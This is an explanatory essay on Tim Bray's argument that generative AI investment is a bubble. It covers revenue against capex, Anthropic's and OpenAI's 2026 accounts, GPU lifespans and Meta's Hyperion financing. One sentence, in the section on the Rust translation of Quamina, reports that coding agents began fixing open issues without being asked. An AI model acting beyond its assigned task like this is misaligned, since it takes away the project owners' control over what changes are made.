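# Tim Bray's view of the generative AI bubble, its economics and his predictions

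## Who Tim Bray is and what he has said about generative AI

Tim Bray is a software engineer who has argued since February 2024 that investment in generative AI is a bubble. Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images from a prompt, usually an instruction in ordinary language. A bubble here means investment at prices that later profits will not justify, whether or not the technology is useful. Bray makes the argument on his blog, "ongoing", where he has written about software, business and photography since 2003.

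Bray is best known as a co-editor of XML, a 1998 standard that gives different programs a common format for exchanging documents and data. He worked at Google in the early 2010s and then at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power from Amazon's data centers. One of his projects there was Ruler, software that picks out the events a customer cares about from a fast stream. By the time he left, quite a few Amazon services were using it, and together they ran millions of events through it every second. He now maintains Quamina, an open-source descendant of Ruler, as a hobby.

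This career gave Bray long experience of cloud infrastructure, but in February 2024 he described himself as an "educated amateur" in AI who had never built a model or looked closely at the mathematics. His closest contact with machine learning at work came in about 2019, when he sat near the AWS team building predictive scaling. That system forecasts how busy a customer's service will be, so that extra servers are already running when the traffic arrives. The team took a long time to tune it, but Bray found its forecasts, up to 72 hours ahead, "frighteningly accurate". Until then he had been cynical about AI, having watched waves of enthusiasm in the 1980s and 1990s come to nothing.

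His judgment is therefore most valuable on the cost of running large numbers of machines. He is a well-read outsider on how far the models will improve, and he mostly refers his readers to journalists and economists on corporate finance. He also has money at stake. In the same February 2024 post, he disclosed that his household lives mainly on savings, which makes him an investor by necessity, and that he expected to lose quite a lot in a crash.

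### The posts, 2023 to 2026

Bray ended his first post about chatbots, "The LLM Problem" (March 2023), by admitting he was uncertain. An LLM, or large language model, is the type of system behind ChatGPT. He asked two chatbots about two historical subjects he knew well, the sexuality of T. E. Lawrence and the Demerara slave rebellion. GPT-3 gave a useful basic introduction to both but confidently got specific facts wrong. Microsoft's Bing chat, which ran on the newer GPT-4 and footnoted its answers, avoided the big errors. He concluded that the technology would have good applications, and that venture capitalists and large technology companies would waste billions on it anyway.

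Bray first set out his financial argument in "Money Bubble" in February 2024. He thought the whole stock market was overpriced after years of low interest rates and rising profits, and that AI was adding to the problem but was not its main cause. He expected AI to do some useful things, perhaps many, but not to produce the profits that investors were counting on.

"AI Angst" (June 2025) started from the cost of generative AI and asked which uses might cover it. Bray was fairly warm about programming, doubtful about business communication and wholly negative about education, where he saw students using the software to avoid learning. Soon afterwards he described trying AI on a tiny programming problem and reported that it was "not useless". He regretted that piece within a week. In *The Real GenAI Issue* (6 July 2025), he wrote that he had ignored the two central questions: what the technology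 is meant to do and what it really costs.

Bray's forecasts are in "GenAI Predictions", from the second half of 2025, probably late summer or early autumn. His blog's index of AI posts lists it after the July post and before one on Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's xAI launched in late October. He introduced the forecasts by warning that there was "a pretty good chance" he was completely wrong.

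By December he was treating the crash as certain and asking how much damage it would do. In *Thin Spots In the AI Bubble* (2025), which his index lists as "After the Bubble", he expected a bad aftermath because the chips wear out quickly and technology companies keep debt off their own books. The post is one of his angrier pieces, and in it he wrote that the people demanding fealty to generative AI "richly deserve" their coming losses, though he hoped the consequences for everyone else would be milder than he feared.

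In three posts in February 2026, Bray returned to programming, with Quamina as the test case. Rob Sayre, a programmer Bray knew, had used Anthropic's model Claude to write a series of improvements. Bray reviewed them, accepted most, and found that Quamina now ran about twice as fast. Another former colleague, Rishi Baldawa, had Claude translate the whole program from the programming language Go into Rust. During that work, the AI agents began fixing unsolved problems from the Go version's public list without being asked. In the third post, "Open Source and GenAI?", Bray cautiously concluded that he would probably use the tools for well-defined, non-strategic jobs and keep every existing standard for reviewing code. He would not tell executives to throw out their engineering culture in the hope of enormous gains.

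Web searches found nothing that Bray wrote about AI between March and early December 2026, so the February posts are the latest known statement of his view. The search results are only weak evidence that he stopped writing about it.

### Useful technology and sound investment

Bray's position rests on the difference between whether a technology works and whether it is worth its price, which is easy to miss in arguments about AI. If a company spends $100 on a machine that earns $60 over its working life, the company loses $40, even if the machine works perfectly and customers love it.

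Bray has said explicitly that he thinks the technology works. "There is a there there," he wrote in February 2024, asking readers not to call him an "AI skeptic". He had no patience with people who dismissed language models as glorified Markov chains, a much older and simpler technique that picks each word by looking only at the few words before it. He was most impressed by how the models handled prompts, which he thought critics overlooked. Even when a chatbot's answer was wrong, it consistently addressed the substance of the question, which he regarded as serious engineering.

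Blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, is his example of the opposite case. He said a brilliant future was promised for it year after year, but it never did anything useful. He drew a general test from the comparison, which is that technologies that change the world tend to show obvious benefits even in their earliest forms, so engineers bring them into organizations before management notices. In 2024 he used the test to urge caution about generative AI, which he compared to self-driving cars. He had reason to be wary of that comparison, because in about 2010 he had loudly predicted that self-driving cars would soon be everywhere.

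Programming tools have since done fairly well on Bray's own test. By June 2025 he reported that talented programmers whose integrity he trusted kept telling him that language models helped them get work done, and he thought it very unlikely that they were all lying or fooled. The Quamina results then gave him first-hand evidence, though from a small project with a careful and expert reviewer. His view of the economics did not change. timbray (2026) conceded on the social network Mastodon that same February that the technology might make sense, but said he "totally can't see sense in the economics".

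The two questions are separate but related, because a more capable product can command a higher price. Part of Bray's reason for expecting disappointment in 2024 was technical. He thought human intelligence combines language with a store of facts and abilities such as estimation and invention, a bundle he called "meaning". He also thought anyone who expected it to be easy to teach this to the models was a fool. That part of his case has weakened as the models have improved, since an agent that finds and fixes open problems in a codebase is doing more than producing plausible sentences.

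By 2026 he relied on a different reason, one that holds even if the models are excellent. He argued that the rival coding assistants were nearly identical and that free open-source versions would follow, so no seller could charge much for long. If he is right, most of the benefit of a good tool goes to its users and little to the investors who paid for its development. He also doubted that the benefit was as large as enthusiasts claimed. Reviewing Claude's contributions took him about as long as reviewing a person's, and if code is written faster but reviewed no faster, the delay just moves to the review stage.

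### Carbon and jobs

Bray has two further objections, unrelated to whether investors get their money back. One is the carbon dioxide from generating electricity for data centers. He raised AI's energy use in 2023 and has returned to it repeatedly, most strongly in June 2025, when he wrote of "gigatons of carbon" that endangered his children's future.

The July post set off a long argument about this on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers (a copy of the thread is on frontpage, a mirror site). The main reply was that an individual's use of AI consumes very little energy. Thomas Ptacek, whose essay defending AI coding tools Bray had largely endorsed a month earlier, commented under the name tptacek. He put the carbon emissions from a chatbot's answer at about those of a couple of Google searches, and suggested that critics had carried the complaint over from cryptocurrency,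 where it was justified. Another commenter cited a figure from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query. At one question every two minutes, that comes to about 10 watts, the draw of an LED light bulb. Someone pointed out that Altman is not a disinterested source, but his figure would have to be many times too low before a casual user's share looked alarming.

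A commenter called shawndrost gave the best answer to this by looking at data centers' total electricity use. US data centers used 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 and 176 in 2023, about 4.4% of national consumption that year. The US Department of Energy expected them to use between 325 and 580 by 2028. Emissions from American power stations had been falling for years because demand was flat while gas, wind and solar replaced coal. Fast-growing demand threatened to end that decline, especially as many new data centers were to run on gas. Ptacek objected that chatbots could not have caused most of the growth up to 2023, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Shawndrost replied that the concern was the construction boom that began around then, and recalled a McKinsey estimate that AI accounted for roughly three-quarters of it.

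A single query can use little energy even as total consumption grows rapidly. The light-bulb comparison is a fair reply to anyone who feels guilty about asking a chatbot a question, but it doesn't answer Bray's complaint, which is about the construction boom. His use of gigatons is harder to defend. At the US grid's average of about 0.37 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the 176 terawatt-hours used by all US data centers in 2023 come to about 65 million tonnes. That is less than a tenth of a gigaton, and most of the data centers' work that year had nothing to do with generative AI. Reaching gigatons would require adding up worldwide data center emissions over several years.

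In February 2026 Bray made an exception for his own profession. He cited an estimate by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, that the world has about 21 million software developers, under 1% of its workers, and reasoned that so few people could not noticeably raise global emissions. That headcount probably understates their effect on emissions. Coding agents work by trial and error, and Bray himself had written cheerfully in 2025 about an agent that might need 25 prompts to produce correct code. One programmer running several agents can use far more computing power than a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe.

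His other objection is to the purpose of the investment. Bray believes that companies are paying for generative AI to get rid of staff, and that they will accept worse products as a result. In *Thin Spots In the AI Bubble* he criticized the economist Paul Krugman and the investor Paul Kedrosky for asking whether consumers would ever spend enough on AI to repay its backers. He agreed that they would not, but thought investors were paying for the higher profits that would follow if cheaper software replaced tens of millions of knowledge workers (people such as analysts and programmers, who work with information). He then wondered who would still have the income to buy what these companies sell.

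Several Hacker News commenters answered that labor-saving machinery has made people richer in the long run, and one expected cheaper software to create more work for programmers because many shelved projects would become affordable. Others replied that owners had taken most of the recent productivity gains. Bray's language on this point draws partly on the writer Cory Doctorow's. In February 2026 he said he wanted "centaurs, not reverse centaurs", meaning that machines should assist people rather than the other way round. Pluralistic's *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), an essay on Doctorow's blog, announced a book on the theme, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to AI*.

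Bray's pessimism about AI's finances makes both objections less pressing. If AI cannot replace knowledge workers profitably, most of them will keep their jobs, which he has said gives him some comfort. A crash would also leave fewer data centers drawing power. AI companies' programs also copy websites on a huge scale to gather training data. When an open-source developer complained on Mastodon about having to block more than a million internet addresses to keep these programs out, Bray replied that his biggest hope was for the traffic to fall by an order of magnitude once the bubble pops.

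## Can the revenue pay for the spending?

Bray's financial argument starts with how much generative AI costs to build and run. In February 2024 he noted that Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, the processors that run most generative AI models, had taken in $60.9 billion in 2023, up 126% in a year, at a 75% margin. Nvidia's customers had to cover that cost while competing for a small group of engineers he believed were the best paid in the world. He reasoned that a product so expensive to make needs enough people and businesses willing to pay a high price for it.

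Bray accepted that some uses might qualify, but he bet that advertising would not pay for them. So far he is right. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and in August it said its advertising income was on course for $1 billion a year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts the company's total run rate (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $50 billion, so advertising supplies around 2% of it.

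By June 2025 the sums had grown. Bray cited $306 billion of venture capital going into AI startups and a McKinsey article that put the cost of the race to build data centers at $7 trillion. Google planned $75 billion of capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers. He guessed that Google accounted for at most a quarter of the cloud companies' total. He then looked at three uses of AI that might earn the money back.

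### Schools, offices and programmers

Bray saw no coherent case for generative AI in education and did not estimate what schools or students might spend on it. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, replied under the post that a teaching assistant available at any hour is very useful to people who use it responsibly, but that it is also the world's most effective tool for cheating.

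Bray suspected that most of the people hoping to get rich from AI were counting on its use in business communication, which he was "pretty negative" about. He said he would probably throw away any email with the colorless polish of 2025's models without reading it. He also found it perverse that some people would use AI to lengthen what they write while others used it to shorten what they read. Google had raised the price of his family's Workspace account from $6 to $7 per user per month and linked the increase to Gemini, its AI model. He asked whether an extra dollar a month could make the technology profitable.

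At a dollar a month, or $12 a year, Google would need 6.25 billion paying users to take in $75 billion. That is about three-quarters of everyone alive. Chips and buildings last longer than a year, so if Google spent the $75 billion only once, it could spread the cost over five years. It would then need $15 billion a year, or 1.25 billion users. But if Google spends $75 billion every year, by the fifth year it would have to cover a fifth of that year's purchases and a fifth of each of the previous four years'. The total is again $75 billion a year, which requires 6.25 billion users.

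Bray found coding the most convincing use, but he doubted that there were enough programmers, or that they would pay enough, to cover the investment. He expected excellent open-source models to hold prices down. One reader, Jesús Flores, who had programmed professionally for 15 years, replied that OpenAI's coding tool was worth far more to him than the $20 a month he paid. Another, Colin Nicholls, predicted that the price would rise to $30 and then $60 once people depended on the tool.

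Coding tools also do best on Bray's test from 2024, that engineers adopt world-changing tools before their managers notice. As he put it: "The CIO is the last to know" (the chief information officer runs a company's computing). Within a week, a reader told him that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, was already "legit useful". Bray (2026) recounted in *Open Source and GenAI?* that, two years later, code written by Claude reached his own project in much the way he had described.

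Coding agents pass the test, but it has become harder to apply. Many organizations now push their staff to use AI, so heavy use no longer proves that engineers chose it. In June 2025, one of Bray's readers outside the technology industry was already complaining of constant directives to adopt AI. The test is also little help in judging price, because tools that slip in unnoticed are usually free or cheap enough for an engineer without a budget, and a company would hardly overlook an AI bill of $10 million a year.

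### Why counting seats gives too low an answer

If all 21 million of the world's software developers, by Bray's figure, paid $20 a month for AI coding tools, they would bring in about $5 billion a year. At $200 a month, they would bring in about $50 billion. Bray used the headcount to argue about carbon and did not make this revenue calculation. In *Open Source and GenAI?* he called the computing needed for such a small market "rounding error measured on the Great GenAI Overbuild scale".

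Most of the spending comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In February 2026, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) put the investment announced by the four biggest platform companies at $650 billion. By May, reports put the hyperscalers' capital spending for the year at about $725 billion. Spread over five years, that is $145 billion a year. Payments from the world's developers would cover 3% of that annual amount at the lower price and about a third at the higher one.

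This comparison is rough. It makes AI look worse than it is by charging the whole $725 billion to one product, when the same data centers also run search engines, online shops and ordinary cloud services. But it also leaves out electricity, staff, and everything the companies spent before 2026 or will spend afterward. The chips may also last less than the five years assumed here.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that customers pay per user. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue now comes from charges for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, rather than from subscriptions. These charges grow with the amount of work done, and a programmer can leave a group of agents running all night, while a person can ask a chatbot only so many questions in a day.

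In an extreme case that Willison describes on his blog, the developer of Spawn, a game product built by agents running on Anthropic's Fable model, reported spending more than $3 million a month on tokens, 30 times the payroll. The same money would buy 15,000 subscriptions at $200 a month. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, as much as a $200-a-month subscription costs for a year. OpenAI was using its own product, so this usage brought in no revenue and may have cost the company far less than the list price. But both examples show how much AI one technical worker can use, and Bray did not allow for usage on that scale in his 2025 arithmetic.

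### Revenue and profit in 2026

The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, which is more than all the world's developers together would pay at $200 a month each. Not all of that revenue comes from programming, but Landymore credits coding tools with winning Anthropic its lead among corporate customers.

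Many of those customers spend heavily. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, counts more than 1,900 that had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous 12 months, and about 250 above $10 million. The filing also puts net revenue retention at roughly 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Bray had said in 2024 that businesses would have to accept a high price, and many now do. His doubt about whether enough buyers existed was reasonable in June 2025, but it now looks mistaken.

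His case is stronger on profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its only profitable quarter in the past seven, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

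Anthropic also reports an "adjusted" operating margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this figure leaves out the donation charges and the shares the company gives staff as pay. A margin of 15% on $17 billion is about $2.5 billion, which implies that stock pay was roughly $1.1 billion. Excluding the donations is reasonable when judging the underlying business. Excluding stock pay is harder to justify, because the company would otherwise have to pay staff in cash, and new shares dilute existing owners. With only the donations removed, the margin is about 8%.

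The much larger net losses in the accounts, $23.3 billion for the quarter and $104 billion for the year to September, are less alarming than they look because they come mostly from debt that lenders can convert into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rises, that debt becomes more valuable to its holders, and the accounts record the increase as a loss.

OpenAI is in a much weaker position. Its third-quarter revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss also grew. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based on Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that the loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock pay.

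| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Revenue in the second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted margin | 15% | −109% |
| Operating result including stock pay | $0.6 billion loss | about $13.5 billion loss |

OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue shrank from about $1.50 to $1.09 between the two quarters, but its total loss grew, because revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reports that the company has more than 100 million paying users and that consumers supply about half its revenue. That suggests roughly $15 to $20 per paying user per month, far more than the extra dollar on Bray's Google bill. Even at that rate, OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns.

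OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the quarter, a rate of $108 billion a year. That is no longer tiny compared with the $145 billion annual share of the hyperscalers' 2026 capex. The total slightly understates OpenAI's part, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share. The total is also a poor guide to who is paying for the data centers. When OpenAI spends $2 for every $1 it earns, investors supply the second dollar, and much of it reaches cloud companies as ordinary revenue. Cloud companies' profits can also depend on AI companies' valuations. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, a gain that didn't come from sales to customers.

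Run rates need similar care. In October OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Sacra, which researches startups' finances, estimates Anthropic's run rate at $80 billion at the end of October, well above the $68 billion that its third-quarter accounts imply. Annualizing a fast-growing company's latest month will always give a higher figure than annualizing its latest quarter, but it is also easier to make a single month look good.

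### The bills still to come

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch, $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by around 70% from its third-quarter level to match those payments, not counting salaries.

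That is possible at the current pace. Two more quarters of 47% growth would be enough, but growth had already slowed to that rate from 144% the quarter before. Anthropic warned investors that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". It held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to pay the first year's bill comfortably. Later payments depend on customers' future budgets, which nobody can know yet.

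Competition could also limit revenue, as Bray expected. Anthropic estimated that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so lower prices have slowed growth only a little so far. The long contracts are based on the assumption that lower prices will not slow it much more.

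Investors were willing to take the risk. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such offering on record. At 20 times yearly profit, Anthropic would need to make $75 billion a year in profit to justify that valuation. Even its annualized revenue was below that level in the third quarter and, by Sacra's estimate, had only just passed it by the end of October. The valuation may turn out to be right, but it depends on years of growth and much wider margins.

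Some critics think that the growth will come too late. *What we're talking about when we talk about the AI bubble* (2026), a blog post from May, names the technology writer Ed Zitron as the essential source on this view. According to the post, there is virtually no chance that the industry will become profitable enough before its bills fall due and its current chips become obsolete. This argument is better than one based on a shortage of customers, because it can hold even if revenue grows very fast. Anthropic made a profit in the quarter when the post appeared, which makes "virtually no chance" sound too confident, but one profitable quarter doesn't repay years of investment.

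The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *the ai bubble is all over now baby* that language models are unreliable because they lack an internal model of the world, and that unreliable products can earn only limited profits. He concludes that the economics "don't make sense, and never will", and he expected a collapse in 2026. It had not happened by early December. Customers have been willing to spend billions on imperfect models, perhaps because in programming they can test the output before relying on it, though Marcus could still be right about profits.

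### Paying for AI out of wages

Bray thinks investors expect their return to come from lower wage bills rather than from consumers, which was his objection to Krugman and Kedrosky. If he is right, even a careful count of customers would not measure the return investors expect.

An invented example shows why that prospect attracts so much money. Suppose employers replace 10 million workers who each cost $100,000 a year, saving $1 trillion a year in wages. If AI companies can charge a fifth of the savings, they receive $200 billion a year, more than the $145 billion annual share of the hyperscalers' 2026 capex.

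Each step can fail. The software has to do the work well enough, and in 2024 Bray expected angry customers to cost companies whatever they saved by replacing people. AI companies also have to keep a good share of the savings, which is difficult if several of them sell similar products. Much of today's revenue may have little to do with cutting payrolls. Spawn's developer spends thirty times as much on tokens as on staff, so it must be paying for extra output, or spending ahead of income in the hope of growth.

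Programmers made a similar point in the Hacker News discussion of Bray's July 2025 post. One thought the investment made sense only as a bet on smaller payrolls. Another, majormajor, replied that a company might buy AI because a competitor could use it to do more with the same staff. The company would then have to spend to keep up, even if nobody lost a job.

Bray also asked who would buy the goods if knowledge workers lost their incomes. A single company can cut staff without noticeably affecting its sales, because its employees are a tiny fraction of its customers. If most companies cut staff at once, they lay off one another's customers. Bray described the problem as intrinsic to late-stage capitalism but did not discuss it further.

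But the lost wages would become profits for employers and AI companies, or lower prices for everyone else, and much of that money would be spent again. Total demand would fall if the people who gained this money saved more of it than the workers had, or if the dismissed workers took a long time to find other jobs. That could be very painful, but it is less certain than Bray's question suggests.

It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. Software that replaced tens of millions of workers would earn enormous sums, or at least save them for its customers, so consumer spending would collapse only after AI had succeeded commercially. If AI cannot replace those workers, investors may lose their money, but the workers will keep their wages and go on spending. Evans found investors worrying about both possibilities in February 2026, selling shares in software companies that AI might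 displace while doubting that the spending on AI would pay off. Either fear could prove justified, but Bray's prediction of a crash depends mainly on the second.

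## What a crash would leave behind and who would pay

Past investment bubbles ruined many investors but left equipment that others used for decades. In *After the Bubble* (2025), Bray gives the examples of railways from the 19th-century boom, the power grid from the early electricity boom, and dark fibre (optical cable that sat unused until internet traffic caught up) from the dot-com boom. He expects AI to leave much less. He argues that GPUs burn out and use a great deal of electricity, so new kinds of business couldn't take them over cheaply after a crash.

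The older equipment usually became cheap because its first owners failed. The programmer Sean Goedecke writes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that American companies laid more than 30,000 miles of track in five years during the 19th-century railroad boom. After the crash of 1873, about a third of the railroad companies went bankrupt, and the survivors bought the bankrupt companies' lines at low prices.

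The technology analyst Ben Thompson defends bubbles in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*. Drawing on the economist Carlota Perez, he argues that during a mania investors pay for groundwork that makes little financial sense at the time, and that after the crash everyone else puts it to use. In his account, the dot-com companies mostly lost shareholders' money, while the telecom companies that laid the fibre had borrowed heavily, and many went bankrupt.

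A collapse in the price of AI hardware would therefore not by itself prove Bray right. It would hurt the lenders and help the next users, as the collapse in fibre prices did. The chips would be useless afterwards only if they stopped working or cost more to run than they could earn.

### Depreciation over six years or three

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over several years of a company's accounts. In Bray's example, a company that spends $1 million on equipment and depreciates it over four years records a cost of $250,000 a year. He says management picks the period, which is roughly true, although accounting rules require a reasonable estimate of the equipment's useful life, and auditors check it.

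A large cloud company that depreciates a $100 billion fleet of GPUs over six years records an expense of $16.7 billion a year, compared with $33.3 billion a year over three. It spends the same cash either way, but the longer period raises its reported pre-tax profit by $16.7 billion in each of the first three years. If the chips are worthless after three years, it must write off the remaining $50 billion at once.

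theCUBE Research shows the big cloud companies moving from three- and four-year schedules to about six years by 2024, with AWS using five for its servers. According to SiliconANGLE, changing the assumed life of a trillion dollars' worth of GPUs by one year could move operating income by tens of billions, which it thinks companies this profitable could absorb.

Other companies have used depreciation schedules that were far too long. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) describes Bitcoin miners who depreciated their machines over five years, although more efficient models made them obsolete in about 16 months. Those machines still worked when they became obsolete, whereas Bray's complaint about GPUs is that they break.

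### How often GPUs fail

Bray wrote that training a large model runs the chips "flat out and red hot for days on end" and that they fail much more often than ordinary computer equipment. He acknowledged that nobody would publish hard numbers, but linked to evidence from Meta and, "very unofficially", from Google.

The Meta evidence appears to be the failure log from training Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' high-speed memory caused another 72. The cluster had 16,384 Nvidia H100s, according to Data Center Dynamics, so these 220 faults affected at most 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, a rate of about 9% a year.

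The Llama 3 training log records interruptions, and a chip that interrupts a run may work again after a restart. Even if every GPU or memory fault had destroyed a chip, about three-quarters of the fleet would survive three years and 57% would survive six. Training also makes GPUs look more fragile than they are, because thousands of them run one job together and a single fault can halt them all. The Llama 3 run stopped about every three hours, but at the logged rate of GPU and memory faults, an individual chip would go 11 years on average between them.

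On Hacker News, jsnell objected that Meta's figures imply more than five years between failures, about as long as the accounts assume the chips will last. Another commenter, evanelias, defended Bray by pointing out that servers typically go two or three times their depreciation period between failures, which would make five years a poor result. That would be true if the figure covered only GPU faults, but it fits a count of all 419 interruptions, which includes software bugs and bad network cables, so it understates how reliable the chips were.

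A later Meta training run, on about 32,000 GPUs, had fewer such faults. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, 30% of them caused by GPU and memory faults. With the usual eight GPUs per server, that comes to about 3% of chips a year. Faults in the devices that connect a server's components had become more common, and some involved GPUs. Counting all of them as GPU faults raises the rate to about 5%.

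The Google evidence is much weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* quotes an unnamed specialist at Google's parent company who gave heavily used GPUs three years at most. Goedecke traced the quotation to a tweet by an anonymous investor, and thinks it came from a service that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour for interviews. Google issued a strong denial, which appears in GIXtools' *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*

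Goedecke found better data on Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95% of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from above 90% in the coolest positions to just over 60% in the warmest. Goedecke concedes that newer chips draw more power and may wear out sooner. Still, the head of AWS said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. The evidence Bray cites doesn't show that most GPUs would be dead within a few years of a crash.

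### What an old GPU is worth

A working chip can still lose its value if newer ones do the same job for less. Goedecke gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which supposedly uses twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. A data center that can't get more electricity may do better to throw out its A100s and use the power for B100s.

Fortune (2026) cites a calculation by an analyst named Brightman that puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. He found that an H100 made $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. But his costs include the purchase price, spread over the chip's life, and the return that investors require. Someone who bought the chip for very little at a bankruptcy sale could avoid most of those costs and keep it running as long as the income from renting it out covered electricity, space and repairs.

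Rents are the best available test of whether chips have become obsolete, and over the past year they have moved against Bray. Nvidia launched the H100 in September 2022. By December 2025, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), the chip's rent had fallen from over $8 an hour to around $2.50, and one index put it at $2.10. The article cited this as evidence against the industry's claim that older chips would find plenty of second users.

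Then demand exceeded supply. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) reported that by September 7 an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, up 22% in a month and about half the rent of the much newer B200. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put actual deals in mid-October at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53. These indexes measure different things, so small differences between them mean little, but they all show that a four-year-old design still earns good money.

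At $2.74 an hour, an H100 rented around the clock brings in $24,000 a year. If the chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power bill is about $1,300 a year. Rents could fall by 80% and still be more than three times the power bill, with the rest available for staff, space and repairs. Electricity is a serious obstacle to building more data centers, but it is a small part of the cost of using a chip that someone else has already paid for.

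But today's rents can't show what the chips would earn after a crash. On Hacker News, keeda pointed to strong demand for old GPUs, but evanelias replied that a bubble inflates demand and suggested looking at the server maker Sun Microsystems' revenue after the dot-com crash. A glut of nearly new B200s could also make H100s not worth plugging in, though the next users would then have better chips to choose from.

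Cory Doctorow is as hostile to the AI boom as Bray but more hopeful about what a crash would leave behind. He expects cheap GPUs for people such as climate scientists and visual effects artists, programmers skilled in applied statistics, and open models that run on ordinary computers and do useful tasks such as transcribing audio. Open models may also help keep the old hardware in use. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculates that running them on rented GPUs costs as little as $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens when the chips are fully busy. Ornn's business depends on trade in computing power, but the logic is sound, because anyone can run a free model on a cheap chip without an AI company's permission.

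Bray also leaves out the parts of a data center other than the chips, such as land, power and cooling, which Goedecke puts at 30% to 50% of the total cost. A building with a large grid connection would have some value to almost any cloud company, though less if it is in a remote place chosen for cheap electricity.

Bray's comparison with fibre is strongest on timing. Unused cable can sit in the ground for a decade until demand catches up. GPUs fall further behind newer chips every year, even in storage, so the next users would have to find a purpose for them quickly. An AI crash would probably leave behind several years of very cheap computing, which is worth having but less valuable than a railway.

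### How Hyperion keeps debt off Meta's books

The second half of Bray's post is about who is lending the money. He says technology companies need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers but don't want the debt on their own balance sheets. So they use a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns an asset and carries the debt that paid for it. Bray points to the bond sale for Hyperion, a data center campus that Meta is building in Louisiana.

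Meta (2025) announced the arrangement that October. Meta put land and half-finished buildings into a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, and received about $3 billion in cash. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%.

Beignet Investor, a holding company on Blue Owl's side, borrowed $27 billion by selling bonds, and the Blue Owl funds put in about $3 billion of their own, according to 李 in *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*, a Chinese report that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. Lenders therefore supplied about nine-tenths of the money on that side.

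Meta will rent the whole campus once it is complete, and its rent will pay the bondholders. The first leases last only four years, with options to extend. Lenders were unlikely to lend for decades against four years of rent, so Meta added a guarantee that covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost too much value, Meta must pay the venture, subject to conditions and a cap.

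Suppose Meta leaves after four years, when the venture's lenders are still owed $25 billion, and the campus would sell for only $10 billion. The guarantee would cover the missing $15 billion if the cap allowed it. If the cap were $12 billion, bondholders would lose $3 billion, and the owners would lose everything they had put in. (These amounts are invented.)

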